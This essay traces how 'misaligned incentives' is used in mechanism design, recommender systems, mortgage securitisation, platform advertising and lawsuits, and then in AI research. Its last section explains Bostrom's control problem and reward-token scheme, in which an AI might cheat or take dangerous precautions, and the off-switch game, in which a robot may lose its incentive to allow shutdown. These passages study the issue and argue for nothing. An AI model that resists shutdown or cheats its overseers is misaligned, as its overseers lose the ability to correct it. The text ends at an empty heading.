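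Some goals cannot be achieved under any rules. The Academy's example is a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy, where neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade halfway between the two. Erika gains by overstating her value and Peter by understating his. If their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter. They miss 44% of the sales that would have benefited them both, but those are the sales with the smallest gains, so they still get about 84% of the possible benefit. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can do better if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the trade. Schwartz (2016), in *Info in networked world*, gives a related theorem of Hurwicz's from 1972. In an ordinary exchange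 economy, no direct mechanism can at once make truth-telling everyone's best strategy, achieve all the possible gains from trade and leave nobody worse off than before.

### Who tries the new option?

Researchers have applied the same theory to recommender systems, usually treating the recommender as the mechanism and users or creators as the agents. In *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users*, Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2018) describe an "inherent mis-alignment of incentives" between a system's goal of learning about the options and each user's goal of taking the best option now.

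Suppose option A always gives a user 0.6, while option B gives either 1 to everyone or 0 to everyone, with equal chance, and one trial reveals which. A hundred users arrive one after another. The first user to try B expects 0.5 instead of 0.6, so she gives up an expected 0.1. If B turns out to be good, which happens half the time, each of the other 99 users gains 0.4, so their total expected gain is $0.5\times 99\times 0.4=19.8$. Yet no self-interested user tries B, because each expects more from A, and so each leaves the next user knowing no more than she did.

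The conflict here is between what each user wants on her own turn and what all of them want as a group, not between users and a greedy company. If they voted before knowing their places in the queue, all hundred users would choose a rule that made the first one try B, because it would raise their average reward from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. In Bahar and colleagues' model, the "system" is a function from past rewards to messages, and its designer judges it by the objective of learning, so the system doesn't need to want anything.

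The obvious remedy is to pay the first user 0.1. That is cheap when one trial settles the matter, but real options vary from day to day, and a designer may need hundreds of trials. Another remedy is to control what users know. Suppose a user thinks there is a one-in-three chance that somebody has already tested B. The recommender suggests A if it has a record that B is bad, and otherwise suggests B, whether because B is good or because nobody has tried it. When she receives a suggestion of B, the chance that B is good is

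$$\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac23}=0.6$$

This makes B just worth trying. She can't tell whether she is the first to test it, and the chance that the suggestion is based on good news about B is enough to persuade her.

The method breaks down if users tell each other about their experiences. Bahar and colleagues illustrate this with an innkeeper who knows one good seafood restaurant but is allergic to shellfish, so he must rely on his guests to find out about a new one. Each guest meets the previous one at check-in and learns where he ate and whether he enjoyed it. A guest who hears of a bad meal at the new restaurant will avoid it, and the next guest will copy her, assuming she had a reason. Earlier schemes for encouraging trials fail here, even if guests see only where their predecessor ate.

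The innkeeper's recommendation is incentive compatible if a guest who knows the message and the previous guest's report values the recommended restaurant plus any payment at least as much as the other restaurant. Bahar and colleagues meet this condition in three phases. In the first, guests choose for themselves. If all the early guests try the new restaurant and most like it, the innkeeper tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to announce the good news or hide it. In the second phase, he sends guests back and forth between the restaurants, using the same announcement whether he is hiding good news or knows very little. He weights the coin so that guests are just willing to go along. He needs some money to cover small errors in this balance, but the total can be as small as he likes if he has enough guests. In the third phase, once he has seen enough meals, he recommends the better restaurant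 to everyone.

However, Bahar and colleagues assume that the new restaurant looks better at first, so their model doesn't cover the case of A and B. If everybody expects 0.5 from B, the first person to try it needs another reason, such as curiosity or a fee.

### Hiding the experiment

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets*, use no payments and relax the test a recommendation must pass. In their model, a user can only accept the recommended item or leave. She accepts if she expects at least as much from it as her opportunity cost, which is the time or money it takes up. The platform mixes an item it knows to be good with one nobody has tried. It tells the user how often it experiments and what past users got, but not which item she is getting.

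If her opportunity cost is 0.55, she would never knowingly accept B, which she expects to pay 0.5. But she will accept an unlabelled recommendation that is B with probability $p$ and A otherwise, as long as $0.5p+0.6(1-p)\ge 0.55$, so the platform can experiment up to half the time. Dai and colleagues' actual rule is more cautious, since the platform has only sample averages to go on:

$$p=\frac{\lambda}{2(c-M)+\lambda}$$

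where $c$ is the opportunity cost, $M$ is the average reward of past users, and $\lambda$ is a safety margin of at most three-quarters of the gap between the good item's value and $c$. With $M=0.5$, the largest permitted margin gives a rate of 27%. Bad results lower $M$ and so reduce the rate. They prove that users who reason in this way will always follow the recommendation.

The proof needs at least one item known to be worth more than its cost. It also allows the platform to experiment every time if past rewards have averaged at least $c$, which makes sense only if users treat that average as a fair guide to an untried item. Most importantly, the scheme is incentive compatible partly because the user can't ask for A. If she could, she would, because 0.6 is more than she would get from any mixture of A and B. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their condition differs from the usual one,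 which requires the recommended item to be the best of all those available. They defend their condition for services such as Uber, where customers see only the rides they are offered.

They do protect regular users by barring the platform from experimenting on someone if one more disappointment would push her share of disappointing visits above a set tolerance. A user with a tolerance of 10% is safe from experiments for her first nine visits. If opportunity costs are private, the platform can't guarantee that everybody will follow its advice, so a second version of the algorithm mixes all the items and learns from refusals as well.

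### When every creator chases the same audience

Creators also respond to what a platform rewards. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) examine payment rules with two attractive properties. The rules are merit-based, meaning that more relevant work earns at least as much as less relevant work, and no creator's pay rises because a rival has improved. They are also monotone, meaning that the total paid to creators for serving a user never falls when one of them becomes more relevant to that user. Rules that divide money by exposure or engagement have both properties, and Yao and colleagues regard them as standard in the industry.

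An example with ten creators and twenty users shows how these rules can go wrong. Eleven users want the same popular topic, and the other nine each want a different niche topic. Each creator can cover only one topic, and each user looks only at the top result. The best arrangement puts one creator on each topic, which serves all twenty users.

Suppose a creator who is the only one to serve a user perfectly earns 1 from that user. Under a monotone rule, ten creators who all serve the same user perfectly must earn at least 1 in total, or 0.1 each. If all ten choose the popular topic, each earns at least 1.1 from its eleven users, while a creator who left for a niche would earn 1. Popular content earns a creator more whatever the others choose, so all ten make it and the nine niche users get nothing. Eleven of the twenty users get what they want, and this proportion approaches half as the example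 grows. If users look at the top $K$ results instead of one, welfare in a large market of this kind is at most $K/(K+1)$ of the best possible, so the loss is about a sixth when $K$ is 5.

Yao and colleagues keep merit but drop monotonicity. In the simplest version of their alternative, the top creator earns the amount by which her relevance exceeds the runner-up's. Two equally good creators on the popular topic would then earn nothing, and either could earn 1 by moving to a niche. Under the best version, a creator's reward equals what users would lose if her work disappeared. The winner of the second-price auction likewise makes a profit of 20, the difference between her value for the painting and that of the person who would otherwise have won it.

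Under this rule, a creator who changes topic gains or loses exactly as much as everyone does together. That is about as close to perfect alignment as a payment rule can come, but it guarantees only that one equilibrium is the best. Every equilibrium is optimal in the example with popular and niche topics, but in other settings creators might settle on a worse one. Yao and colleagues use simulated creators to show that the rule does better more generally. They also assume that the platform can measure relevance perfectly, which removes the problem of distorted performance measures. A platform might also have trouble explaining to creators why the pot shrinks when they all improve.

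### Advice that people would rather ignore

Sometimes each person has a reason to disobey a recommendation that would help everyone. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, study a small road network with an upper route, a lower route and a shortcut that uses the congested part of each. If half the drivers take the upper route and half the lower, every journey takes 1.5 units of time. A single driver who then switches to the shortcut needs only 1. But when everyone takes the shortcut, every journey takes 2, and no driver can save time by switching back.

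A recommender could tell half the drivers to go up and half to go down, but this wouldn't be incentive compatible. Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that, in large congestion games of this type, if drivers are fully informed, any recommendations they are willing to follow lead to the same result as no recommendations. They therefore replace the informed drivers with simple learning programs, which estimate from experience how long each route takes after each signal. Their recommender sees all these estimates and chooses signals that make the programs rate the shortcut as worse than it is, which they call "tricking" the programs. With 93 different signals, the recommender brings travel times close to the best possible, but with only three, travel times are about the same as without a recommender.

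In an appendix, they call a recommendation *aligned* if it names the route the driver ranks first, by his own estimates, after receiving it, and *misaligned* otherwise. An aligned recommendation is therefore one the driver would follow, whether or not it is good for him. A misaligned one might get him home sooner. If the recommender "knowingly" gives a misaligned recommendation, they call it manipulative, though a program "knows" only in the sense that the driver's estimates are among its inputs.

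They infer that there can be a trade-off between welfare and alignment. In their simulations, a recommender that ignored alignment usually produced the shortest journeys, while one that gave aligned recommendations whenever it could agreed with the drivers more often but saved less time. But when the programs started with misaligned estimates and chose at random more than about 8% of the time, the aligned recommender also produced the shortest journeys. Real drivers are more complex and less transparent than these programs, so the results show that such a trade-off is possible, but not how large it would be on a road.

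### Platforms as the players

In all of these models, the recommender sets the terms and people respond. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*. A user's software requests recommendations from several competing platforms and chooses among them. The platforms are now agents in the economic sense, with a payoff from being chosen, and the rule the software follows is the mechanism.

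Each platform can exaggerate its item's relevance without penalty. If the user's software takes these claims at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum, because claiming less would only reduce its chance of being chosen. Since all the claims are identical, the software chooses at random. Suppose that four platforms offer items truly worth 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to a user. If she had always used the second platform, she got 0.6. With access to all four she gets 0.5 on average, even though the first platform's item is much better for her. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that platforms will necessarily end up in this equilibrium.

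Their remedy is to have the software keep a record of how far each platform's past items fell short of its claims, and subtract this from new claims. Platforms needn't become honest. If one always claims 1 and delivers 0.9 while another always claims 1 and delivers 0.3, the software can soon tell them apart. What matters is that each platform exaggerates by a fairly steady amount. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average loss from exaggeration is then at most

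$$\frac{n}{\nu\eta T}+\frac{\delta}{2\nu}$$

where $n$ is the number of platforms, $T$ the number of times the user has chosen, $\eta$ the speed at which the record updates, $\nu$ the randomness of her choices, and $\delta$ the range over which a platform's exaggeration varies. More platforms mean more records to build, and the user learns about only one platform each time. In one of their examples, a user leaves a platform worth 0.6 for a market of 32, of which one is worth 1 and the other 30 nothing. Over her first 16 choices she averages at most 0.1.

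Competition also had mixed results in the simulations. In an artificial market where platforms learned how much to exaggerate, users without the credibility check did worse on average than if they had stayed on their original platform. With the check, they eventually gained an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, although about a third were still worse off. In a second market, built from Amazon product listings, the check again reduced the harm from exaggeration, but Zheng and colleagues couldn't establish that users were better off than on their original platform. The platforms in that market offered more similar items, so users had less to gain from looking elsewhere.

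## Institutions and business models called misaligned

Many of the arrangements that people call misaligned are chains of contracts with no single author, unlike an auction, whose rules the auctioneer writes. People object to what the whole chain does, although the parties to each contract had their own good reasons for signing it. Mortgage lending in the United States before the 2008 financial crisis is a useful case because economists have tried to measure how much the chain changed lenders' behaviour.

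### The path of a mortgage

A mortgage lender can collect two kinds of information about an applicant. "Hard" information, such as a credit score, is easy to put in a contract. "Soft" information, such as how secure the applicant's job looks, takes a loan officer time to collect and is difficult to pass on. A lender that keeps the loan has good reason to collect both, because it loses money if the borrower stops paying.

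In *securitisation*, the lender instead sells the loan to a firm that pools it with many others. The firm divides the right to the repayments into slices that absorb losses in a fixed order, and sells the slices to investors.

| Party | What it decides | When it gets its money | Cost to it if the borrower defaults in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that sells its loans | Whom to lend to, and how carefully to check | When it sells the loan | Little, apart from its reputation |
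| Firm that pools the loans | Which loans to buy | When it sells the slices | Little, unless it kept some slices |
| Investor | Which slices to buy, going by the hard information | Over the life of the loans | The loss, once the slices below have absorbed their share |

Shah follows the mortgage further, to the sellers of insurance against default, the firms that repackage that insurance, and the taxpayers who may have to rescue a failing bank.

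This diagnosis doesn't require anyone in the chain to want bad loans. The lender makes loans that the pooling firm will buy, and the pooling firm buys what investors will take. But the lender, who is best placed to find out about the borrower, has the least to lose from being wrong about him. The diagnosis might still be false, because investors know that lenders are tempted to be careless, and contracts often oblige a lender to take back a loan that goes bad soon after the sale.

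### Borrowers just above and just below 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2008, final version 2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues looked for borrowers who differed only in how easily a lender could sell their loans. American lenders summarise a person's credit history in a FICO score, which usually falls between 500 and 800. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, issued guidelines cautioning against lending to people with scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb. A lender could then sell a loan to someone at 621 more easily than a loan to someone at 619, though the two borrowers posed almost the same risk.

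Keys and colleagues examined more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with little or no proof of the borrower's income, they found on average about 110% more securitised loans just above the credit-score threshold than just below it. Borrowers just above it should default slightly less because their scores are better, but their default rate within two years was 10–25% higher, an extra half to one percentage point on an average of about 5%. Interest rates and the size of loans relative to the value of the house hardly differed across the threshold, so they conclude that lenders had checked the borrowers above it less carefully.

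They found no such gap in defaults among borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. Lenders sold twice as many of these loans just above the comparable threshold of 600 as just below it, but had less soft information to neglect. The timing of defaults gives the explanation only limited further support. Lenders had to take back loans that defaulted within three months, and the gap opened at around four, but a default meant being at least 60 days late, and few borrowers could have fallen that far behind much sooner.

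Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer a rival explanation. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders to give applicants with credit scores above 660 only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae set similar tiers, and both companies wrote the cutoffs into the software that most lenders used. On this account, lenders checked an applicant with a score of 619 more carefully because the guidelines told them to, and would have done so whether or not the loan was easy to sell.

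In their model, a lender might use such a cutoff even if it kept every loan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed check costs \$1 per \$100 lent and catches half of the applicants who would default, and that defaulters repay nothing. If a share $d$ of applicants with a given score would default, the check saves $100\times\tfrac12 d$ dollars, so it pays for itself only when $d$ is above 2%. The lender therefore checks everyone when $d$ is just above 2%, and about 1% of those loans go bad, but it checks nobody when $d$ is just below 2%, and about 2% go bad. The default rate doubles at the cutoff even though the lender bears every loss and its incentives are sound.

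To tell the explanations apart, Bubb and Kaufman used data that include the loans lenders kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jump at 620 and at 660, but the share of loans sold does not. According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues replied that this comparison wrongly pooled loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans bought by private firms. Bubb and Kaufman answer that the two markets overlapped, because 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both types of owner at different times. They add that lenders kept using the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

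The two teams also disagree about Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against predatory lending and soon relaxed them. Keys and colleagues found that the gap at 620 shrank while the laws were in force, when rating agencies were reluctant to rate loans from those states, and quickly returned once the laws were relaxed. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, and they find that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

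Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the stronger argument about the threshold, since easier sales are unlikely to explain a jump in defaults if lenders didn't sell a larger share of the loans. But selling loans may still have done harm. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data on both sold and bank-held loans and again found an effect on screening, but only for subprime loans with little documentation. This narrower diagnosis is more convincing. Lenders securitised about two-thirds of all new mortgage lending in both 1993 and 2006, so securitisation as such can't explain what went wrong in between. In the subprime market, however, the share rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

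The diagnosis implies that the people who choose the loans should bear some of the loss. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required securitisers, lenders or both to keep a 5% interest in the mortgages they securitise. Whether 5% is enough depends on what checking costs. Suppose a \$500 check would lower the chance of default on a loan from 5% to 4%, and each default loses \$80,000. The check saves \$800 on average, so a lender that keeps the whole loan will do it. A lender that keeps 5% saves only \$40 and won't. It would have to keep at least five-eighths of the loan to recover the cost of the check. A pooling firm that keeps 5% of many loans might press lenders to check more, but it too would save only \$40 per loan. In the detailed rule they wrote in 2014, regulators also exempted mortgages that meet a federal standard for the borrower's ability to repay, which include most ordinary home loans.

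### Who pays when a system fails

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, brought this way of thinking into computing with his 2001 paper "Why Information Security Is Hard". He asked who lost money when insecure systems failed, while his colleagues mostly treated insecurity as a technical problem to be solved with better encryption and access controls.

Anderson's best example is the cash machine. In the United States, if a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund her unless it could show that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible. British banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, even though the rule favoured them. Anderson attributes this to carelessness among staff who knew that complaints would fail. British and American banking differ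 in other ways too, so the comparison isn't proof, but his explanation implies that British banks would take more care with the same machines if they had to pay for disputed withdrawals.

Anderson and Tyler Moore generalised the point in *Science* in 2006, arguing that systems are especially likely to fail when the people who guard them are not the people who suffer from the failure. The owner of a home computer may buy software to protect his own files, but he has little reason to pay for software that stops criminals using his machine to attack a shop's website. The medical record systems that hospital managers buy tend to protect the hospital's interests better than the patients' privacy. In all these cases, Anderson and Moore would change the rule about who pays.

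Economists also use "alignment" in a quite different sense, which comes from Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics. Williamson asked why firms buy some things on the market and make others themselves, and answered that different transactions suit different forms of organisation. A company can buy paper clips from anyone, but a power station built next to a coal mine depends on that mine, so its owner will want a long contract or will want to own the mine. A transaction is "aligned" in Williamson's sense when the form of organisation that governs it keeps the costs of dealing low. If the power station's owner bought coal on the open market each week, the arrangement would be misaligned even if nothing were wrong with how any individual was paid. Someone applying Williamson's approach to mortgages would ask whether a loan that depends heavily on soft information should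 be sold to strangers at all.

### Advertising and search

In 1998, two years before Google began selling advertisements, the Stanford doctoral students Sergey Brin and Larry Page published a paper describing their prototype of the search engine. In an appendix, they explained why they distrusted search engines funded by advertising. Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how telephones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money from telephone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them. They expected such engines to favour advertisers over users, and noted that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. They thought advertising created enough "mixed incentives" that it was important to have a competitive and transparent search engine in the academic world.

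The appendix identifies the party, what pays it, and whose interests suffer, but it leaves out the incentive to keep results good. A search engine with bad results loses searchers, and advertisers won't pay to reach people who have left. Economists use models of biased intermediaries to work out which incentive is stronger. In a 2011 model by Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien, an intermediary that knows exactly which shop a customer wants may still send her to another one first, accepting fewer visitors in exchange for more money from each.

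Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor showed in 2019 that an intermediary's bias towards a seller doesn't always hurt customers. The effect depends on whether sellers gain by treating customers better or worse. If a favoured seller can count on a stream of customers whatever it charges, it will raise its price, and customers will lose. But if its best response to the extra demand is to improve its product, because each improvement now reaches more buyers, customers may end up better off than with an impartial intermediary. So showing that a seller paid for its place in the results isn't enough to show that customers were harmed.

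Much of the rest depends on competition, for which there is some direct evidence. A US federal court ruled in 2024 that Google, which handled about nine-tenths of American searches, had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. The judge cited a 2020 Google study indicating that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This suggests that the risk of losing users, which should have held Google in check, was small, though it doesn't show that Google did make its results worse.

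### Competition between feeds

Cooper and Arnao, writing in the economics magazine *ProMarket* in 2025, apply the argument to social media. Users pay nothing, so a platform raises its income by making itself more valuable to advertisers. If there were many good substitutes, it would also have to please its users. But people stay where their friends are, and a new platform starts with none of those friends on it. Cooper and Arnao compare a feed to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it without asking whether the guest was trying to eat less.

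Cooper and Arnao argue that advertising gives platforms the wrong aim and that weak competition lets them keep pursuing it. TikTok's rise is a problem for the claim about competition, as they partly admit. A strong rival did appear, and the established platforms copied its feed, which also ranks videos by predicted engagement. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok lives on advertising as well. That is a fair reply, but it makes their argument depend almost entirely on the source of income. A court ruling has also weakened the premise of weak competition. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the US government had not proved that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, still held a monopoly in social networking, because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube.

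More competition might even make things worse. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) model two unequal platforms and a population in which some users ignore the harm that content does them. Harmful content raises engagement, so both platforms have a reason to amplify it. When users leave the dominant platform in this model, everyone can end up worse off, because both platforms may respond by showing more harmful content. If fewer users ignore the harm, both platforms show less of it, but the market may become more concentrated. This result is theoretical and isn't evidence of what happened when TikTok arrived, but it means that breaking up the platforms is not an obvious remedy.

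It is also unclear what counts as users' welfare. Economists usually measure the value of a free service by how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this measure is misleading when a popular product makes life worse for those who don't use it. Suppose a student would rate her life at 0 if Instagram didn't exist, at −5 if she and her friends all use it, and at −15 if they use it and she doesn't. She would need at least 10 to give up her account, so the standard measure records a benefit of 10, yet she would be 5 better off if Instagram didn't exist. In experiments with college students, with real money at stake, they found that TikTok and Instagram had positive value on the standard measure but negative value once they counted the effect on non-users. Large shares of active users would have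 preferred each platform not to exist. College students may feel more pressure to join than most people do.

This creates a bad incentive. According to a Brookings summary of this research, a company can increase demand by making it worse to be without its product, even if the product itself doesn't improve.

### What courts and regulators have faulted

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The plaintiff, a young woman, said that addiction to social media had led to her depression and anxiety. Good Morning America reported that the jurors split ten to two in her favour on every question, including whether the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. They first awarded \$3 million, assigning Meta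 70% of the responsibility, and the total later rose to \$6 million. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care and requires no wish to do harm. The later part of the trial concerned punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud, though malice can include a conscious disregard for people's safety. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies have appealed.

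Social media companies still face thousands of similar lawsuits in American courts, though they have settled some of the most prominent. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* describes settlements worth up to \$18 billion over ten years between Meta and nearly every state, in which Meta also agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The next Los Angeles trial was expected to go ahead against Snap alone, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), after the other defendants settled with both plaintiffs, who had blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. New Mexico also won large sums from Meta, but those cases concerned sexual exploitation and misleading statements about matters such as privacy.

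Plaintiffs have a legal reason to target features like autoplay. The companies argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from claims based on what their users post, and a complaint about the design has a better chance of getting past that defence than a complaint about the videos. When plaintiffs blame the design, their choice partly reflects what the law allows them to sue over, and isn't necessarily a considered view about where the harm comes from.

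The European Union has looked more closely at how the feeds work, though its findings are preliminary and the companies can contest them before any final decision. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Act, listing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender, and faulted TikTok for not adequately assessing how these could harm its users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission reached similar findings about Facebook and Instagram in July. It considered the existing time limits too easy to dismiss, and for TikTok it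 suggested switching off infinite scroll after a certain time, according to a Polish report (Spider's Web, *Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje. Skończy się bezmyślne przewijanie*, 2026).

On 6 November the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's recommender. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, such as videos about sadness or body image, the more of it the feed recommends. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time as a metric for recommendations, give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, and make the controls easier to find. TikTok denies these findings too.

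In all these cases the company is held responsible for the harm. The jury faulted its conduct in designing or running the platform. The Commission's February and July findings concern features of the product, while the November finding is largely a complaint about a performance measure, with different weights as the remedy. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that "the algorithm serves more of the same", but neither the finding nor the remedy depends on the algorithm having an aim of its own. None of the decisions prohibits a company from relying on advertising revenue. If advertising is the underlying cause, a platform that loses infinite scroll still has an incentive to look for another way to hold people's attention.

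### If users paid

Somebody gains from almost every bad outcome, so it is easy to say in hindsight that the incentives were misaligned. The phrase explains something only if the speaker names the party, the payoff and the standard of welfare, and can say what the party would do differently if the payoff changed. Anderson meets these conditions in explaining cash machines. For feeds, the obvious change to consider is in the source of income.

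Suppose a platform can rank its videos in two ways. With ranking A, each user watches for 30 hours a month, but 10% of users get sick of it and leave every month. With ranking B, each user watches for 20 hours, and 8% leave. Advertisers pay \$0.30 per hour of viewing, while a subscription would cost \$8 a month.

| Ranking | Hours per month | Share who leave each month | Average stay | Advertising income per user | Subscription income per user |
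|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10% | 10 months | \$90 | \$80 |
| B | 20 | 8% | 12.5 months | \$75 | \$100 |

An advertising-funded company would choose A and a subscription-funded one would choose B, as critics of advertising predict, but this depends on how many people leave. If only 5% left each month under B, the average user would stay for 20 months and bring in \$120 from advertising, so the advertising-funded company would choose B as well. It might still choose A by mistake, because it can measure hours immediately but must wait many months to see who leaves. The problem would then be its performance measure, and a new source of income might not fix it.

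In a 2008 model of television, Martin Peitz and Tommaso Valletti found that channels funded only by advertising tend to offer programmes that are more alike than those on channels that also charge their viewers. If viewers strongly dislike advertisements, the free channels also show more of them than the paid channels do. These results don't settle whether a paid channel would be any easier to switch off.

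Netflix gives some reason for doubt, because it was playing the next episode automatically about ten years before it sold its first advertisement, when an extra hour of viewing brought it no extra money. Autoplay therefore can't be a product of advertising alone. Perhaps Netflix used it because people who watched more were less likely to cancel. Bursztyn and colleagues' results add another worry about subscriptions. The student who would be happier if Instagram didn't exist would still pay up to 10 for an account, so a company that charged her would profit from her fear of being left out, as would one that showed her advertisements.

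The cleanest test of whether advertising distorts how a feed ranks posts would change the platform's source of income and nothing else. Meta came close to setting one up in 2023, when it began selling Europeans a version of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. Meta earns nothing directly when a subscriber spends an extra hour on either app. If advertising does distort the ranking, Meta should be willing to rank posts differently for subscribers, at least once there are enough of them to cover the cost of a second ranking system.

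## How the economists' vocabulary entered AI research

Software appears as the agent in a principal-agent problem at least as early as Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002). They describe the problem as "delegation in the absence of trust", in which a principal offers incentives to an agent whose values differ from hers. They add that when the agent is a machine, it also describes the world in different terms from the principal. A passenger wants a comfortable ride, for example, while the software driving her car may register only speeds, distances and steering angles. Shapiro and Schachter identify conditions that must hold before a principal can trust such an agent, and prove that it is always possible to create them.

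Economics isn't the only source of the word "alignment" in AI, or of the worry behind it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they can't interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's warning and with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Neither example involves a worker who would rather be doing something else. The paper turns to economics only later, as one of three bodies of related work.

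### Bostrom's two agency problems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the economists' framework explicitly in *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher summarises Bostrom's argument for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. Bostrom distinguishes two agency problems. In the first, which is the familiar kind, the sponsors of an AI project must make sure that the engineers they hire serve the sponsors' interests. In the second, which he calls the control problem, the engineers are the principals and the AI is the agent. They need the AI to keep serving their aims after it becomes more intelligent than they are. Bostrom thinks they would have to solve this problem in advance, because afterwards they might be unable to restrain the AI.

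One measure Bostrom discusses comes close to literal payment. Engineers would build an AI whose final aim is to receive "reward tokens", secret numbers that are worthless to anybody else. The first token would give the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever get, the next 99% of what remained, and so on. Bostrom supposes that cheating would always carry at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating would keep the risk below 1%. The AI would then do slightly better by cooperating. If an AI that lost one token never got another, cooperating would be worth more than $0.99\times 0.99=0.9801$ of the maximum, and cheating at most 0.98.

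This is an incentive constraint like an employer's, and it exists because the engineers deliberately gave the AI a desire of its own that they could use to bargain with it. Bostrom doubts that the scheme would be safe. The AI might distrust the people who hand out the tokens, or worry about who will replace them, and take dangerous precautions. Its principals might also be unable to tell whether its work had helped them.

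### A robot with its owner's payoff

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead remove the conflict of interest. In their game, a human, called the principal, and a robot, called the agent, receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Kerr on rewarding A while hoping for B as evidence that misaligned incentives are an old problem among people. They argue that the agents in economics are people with desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in information, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function, the formula that scores each outcome, could program it in.

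In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, but the robot at first knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Counting only what she makes herself, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot that expects people to make what they like best will conclude that she prefers staples and produce 90 of them. Those are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, provided the robot takes this to mean she likes both about equally.

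The robot has no reason to shirk and the human has no reason to mislead it, so theirs is not an agency problem as Ross or Arrow understood the term. It is closer to the problems in Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, or to Ross's "ice cream cone problem".

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, uses "incentive" for something inside the robot's own calculation. Suppose a robot that aims to benefit its owner is considering an action equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to her. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, and she reliably switches it off when the action would be bad, the average is 5, so the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone. If she chooses wrongly 45% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.95 and the incentive disappears. Nobody pays the robot in either case. *The Off-Switch Game* states that there is no "inherent" misalignment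 between human and robot. Misalignment arises because nobody can specify in advance a reward that is right in every situation.

Conflicts of interest return when a robot serves several people. Suppose two people share a heating system that sets the temperature to the average of their requests. One wants 24 degrees and says so. The other wants 20 and gets it by asking for 16. The heating system does what it is told, but the people who instruct it have a reason to lie, like the participants in Hurwicz's mechanisms. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies an impossibility theorem to the general case of a robot with several human principals.

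### Rewards as incomplete contracts

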